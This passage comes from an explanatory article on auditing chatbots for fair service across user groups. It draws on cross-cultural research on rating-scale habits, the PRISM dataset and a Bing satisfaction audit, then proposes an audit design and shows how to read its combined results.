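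Shared answers don't fully solve this problem either. Suppose Portuguese speakers rate shared cooking answers 5 points lower than English speakers do, and shared legal answers 15 points lower. They could be 5 points harsher in general and have real objections to the legal answers, or 15 points harsher in general and especially like the cooking answers. The model will estimate a general severity of 10, but only because the extra severities must, by convention, average zero across topics. To choose between the explanations, the operator needs some answers that both groups have reason to judge alike, such as a correct train time.

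### Do rating habits differ between countries?

Survey researchers have found that people's use of rating scales differs substantially between cultures. Smith and colleagues analyzed answers from 7,122 adults in 55 cultural groups across 33 nations. They measured acquiescence as a person's average agreement with 19 statements, nine reverse-worded, and extremity as the number of answers at either end of the scale. Differences between groups accounted for about 25% of the variance in acquiescence and 26% in extremity. At 25%, a group's average typically differs from the overall average by about half the standard deviation among individuals.

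These habits partly depend on the form of the question. Participants also read short portraits of people and rated how similar they were to each person. Self-reliant participants tended to agree less with the statements but to rate more of the portraits as similar to themselves. The tendency to give extreme ratings was more consistent between the two formats. A country's level of acquiescence in surveys may therefore be a poor predictor of how its people rate chatbot replies.

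Lu and Bolt (2015), in *Examining the attitude-achievement paradox in PISA using a multilevel multidimensional IRT model*, studied extreme responding among school students in 56 countries, using attitude questions from PISA, an international student assessment. They attributed 31% of the variance in extreme responding to differences between countries. Students in Thailand and Tunisia had nearly the same average on questions about environmental responsibility, but Thai students gave the fewest extreme answers and Tunisian students the most. After a correction for extreme responding, Thai students' attitudes were more positive than Tunisian students' by slightly more than one standard deviation among students in the same country.

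Most students agreed with the statements, so extreme responding, a preference for the ends of the scale, affected these averages by turning "agree" into "strongly agree". It could also raise a group's average rating of a good chatbot and lower its average rating of a bad one.

The correction doesn't always make much difference. Lu and Bolt tested whether extreme responding could explain why students in higher-achieving countries reported enjoying science less. Correcting for it only weakened the correlation from .44 to .39.

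Correcting for differences in scale use can also change a conclusion without settling the question. *Differences in response-scale usage are ubiquitous in cross-country comparisons* (Ulitzsch, Henninger and Meiser, 2024) reanalyzed a reported link between countries' development and people's experiences of love. The original pattern was a curve, with love experiences weakening again at high levels of development. Accounting for extreme responding shrank the standardized estimate of the curve from −0.29 to −0.14, and its interval now included zero. But the intervals before and after the correction overlapped almost completely, so the reanalysis shows that the link is uncertain, not that scale use caused it.

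The researchers recommend trying several corrections because it isn't clear which is best. *The Role of Response Style Adjustments in Cross‐Country Comparisons* (Ulitzsch, Lüdtke and Robitzsch, 2023) likewise found that the choice of correction can greatly affect how countries compare.

#### Why PRISM shows so little difference

Group differences were much weaker in PRISM. Raj found that gender explained only 1.8% of the variance in users' offsets and that region had no reliable effect. But even 1.8% could matter for an average, since it would correspond to a gap of about 3 rating points if the sample were half men and half women.

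The sample was large enough that Raj would almost certainly have detected a regional effect anywhere near 25%. There are several other possible reasons for the contrast with surveys:

- Raj compared regions, which can combine very different cultures, while Smith and colleagues defined groups by characteristics such as ethnicity and religion.
- Nearly all of PRISM's text is in English. Harzing (2006) found that people give more middle answers to questionnaires in English and more extreme answers in their native language, so using English may have hidden some cultural differences.
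- Everyone in PRISM came from the same platform for paid research tasks, and such people may resemble one another more than their compatriots do.
- An offset is an average rating, which is a different quantity from acquiescence or extremity.

Raj's result also doesn't show that PRISM's chatbots served all groups equally well. If people in one region were 5 points more lenient but got replies that were 5 points worse, their offsets would match everyone else's.

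It isn't clear which of these reasons matters most. In any case, an operator should not correct a user's ratings by the average rating habits of their country, since most of the variation in the surveys was between people in the same country or cultural group.

### An audit of a search engine

Search companies face a similar problem when they infer satisfaction from behavior. *Auditing Search Engines for Differential Satisfaction Across Demographics* (Mehrotra, Sharma and colleagues, 2017) examined two weeks of Bing searches by 4 million people in the United States. The study used four measures: whether people rephrased their query, how many results they clicked, how many clicked pages they stayed on for more than 30 seconds, and an estimate of satisfaction based on the search's outcome and the effort it took.

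All four measures looked better for older users, while men and women had similar results. But these measures can also reflect users' habits. For example, someone who reads slowly may stay on a useless page for more than 30 seconds. Older users also searched more often for a particular website, which is an easier task than most.

The researchers first compared people in nearly identical situations by keeping only searches for a particular website in which people entered the same query, saw the same results and ended on the same page. The differences between age groups became much smaller, and there was still no visible gap between men and women. However, this left only 1.2 million of the original 32 million page views, mostly for popular queries. It also excluded people who gave up, so the matching may have removed some of the dissatisfaction the researchers were looking for.

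They then fitted a statistical model to a broader sample, relating each measure to query difficulty with a separate line for every combination of age group, gender and topic. To keep one group's behavior from dominating the difficulty estimate, they ranked the queries within each group and averaged the ranks. Older users still did slightly better, especially on hard queries. But the model did not account for the fact that people can type the same query for different reasons.

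For the final method, the researchers compared pairs of searches for the same query by people from different groups. They counted one person as more satisfied only if the two behaved clearly differently, for example if the other person had to rephrase the query. Older people were counted as more satisfied only slightly more than half the time. This method can miss small real differences in satisfaction because it ignores differences in behavior that are small enough to be due to habit.

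A slight advantage for older users remained, but there was no gap between men and women. Mehrotra and colleagues found the same age pattern in a competing search engine, where they could only use clicks. They suspect that the pattern reflects behavior they did not account for rather than real satisfaction. That is plausible, but the second audit doesn't rule out that both search engines serve older people slightly better.

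### Designing an audit of a chatbot

A chatbot's operator could match conversations by type of task and difficulty, although exact matches would be rare because people write their own prompts. To separate the quality of service from users' rating habits, the operator would also need some answers that several users rate, and a measure of quality that doesn't come from users' ratings.

Having two groups rate the same answers shows whether one group rates more harshly. *The Effect of Response Style on Self Reported Conscientiousness across 20 Countries* used a similar approach, asking people in different countries to rate the same 30 people from descriptions. Its results suggest that response styles partly explain some puzzling country rankings.

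Comparing groups takes far fewer ratings per person than comparing individuals. Suppose 500 people in each group rate four answers each, offsets vary with a standard deviation of 11 points, and single ratings scatter by 20. The difference in average severity then has a standard error of about 1 point. The operator should draw the answers from a large, varied set so that a group's reaction to one of them doesn't decide the result. If the groups rate the shared answers alike, a general difference in severity probably doesn't explain the gap between their ratings of their own chats. But people may rate their own chats by a different standard.

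Measures that don't rely on user ratings show whether the replies themselves differ. The operator could run the chatbot's code, check its factual claims, or check whether users completed their tasks. It should sample conversations at random, including unrated ones, and the checkers should not know the user's group or rating. If one group's replies contain more errors, rating habits cannot be the reason. Human checkers are preferable to a reward model where dialect could affect the model's scores.

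The table shows how to read the combined results if Portuguese speakers rate their own chats 8 points lower than English speakers do:

| Portuguese speakers' ratings of shared answers | Tasks completed in their own chats | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 8 points lower | As many | Harsher rating |
| As high | Fewer | Worse service |
| 8 points lower | Fewer | Harsher rating and worse service |
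| As high | As many | Something that task completion misses |

In the third case, correcting for severity would remove the rating gap and hide the worse service. This could happen if users didn't notice the errors in the replies they received or had come to expect them. In the last case, the replies may have an unsuitable tone, or the group may have uncommon preferences that the chatbot serves badly. The operator would have to ask users what was wrong.

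A group could also have fewer completed tasks because its requests were harder. The operator should report the results with and without matching requests by difficulty. The matched comparison shows whether similar requests get similar help, and the unmatched one shows whether people get the help they need.

Results for each user can reveal problems that a group average hides. Suppose every English speaker completes 80% of their tasks, while 90% of Portuguese speakers complete 86% of theirs and the other 10% complete only 26%. Both groups average 80% (for Portuguese speakers, 0.9 × 86 + 0.1 × 26 = 80). An average over conversations could hide even more, because a user with 500 conversations would count as much as 50 users with 10 each.

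As with the worst-served tenth of PRISM users, some of these low results will be due to chance. If everyone had an 80% chance of completing each task and the operator checked ten tasks per user, the lowest-scoring tenth would average about 56%. The operator should check the lowest-scoring users again on a second set of tasks. If their completion rate stays low, the operator can look for what their requests have in common, such as a language, a dialect or a type of task.
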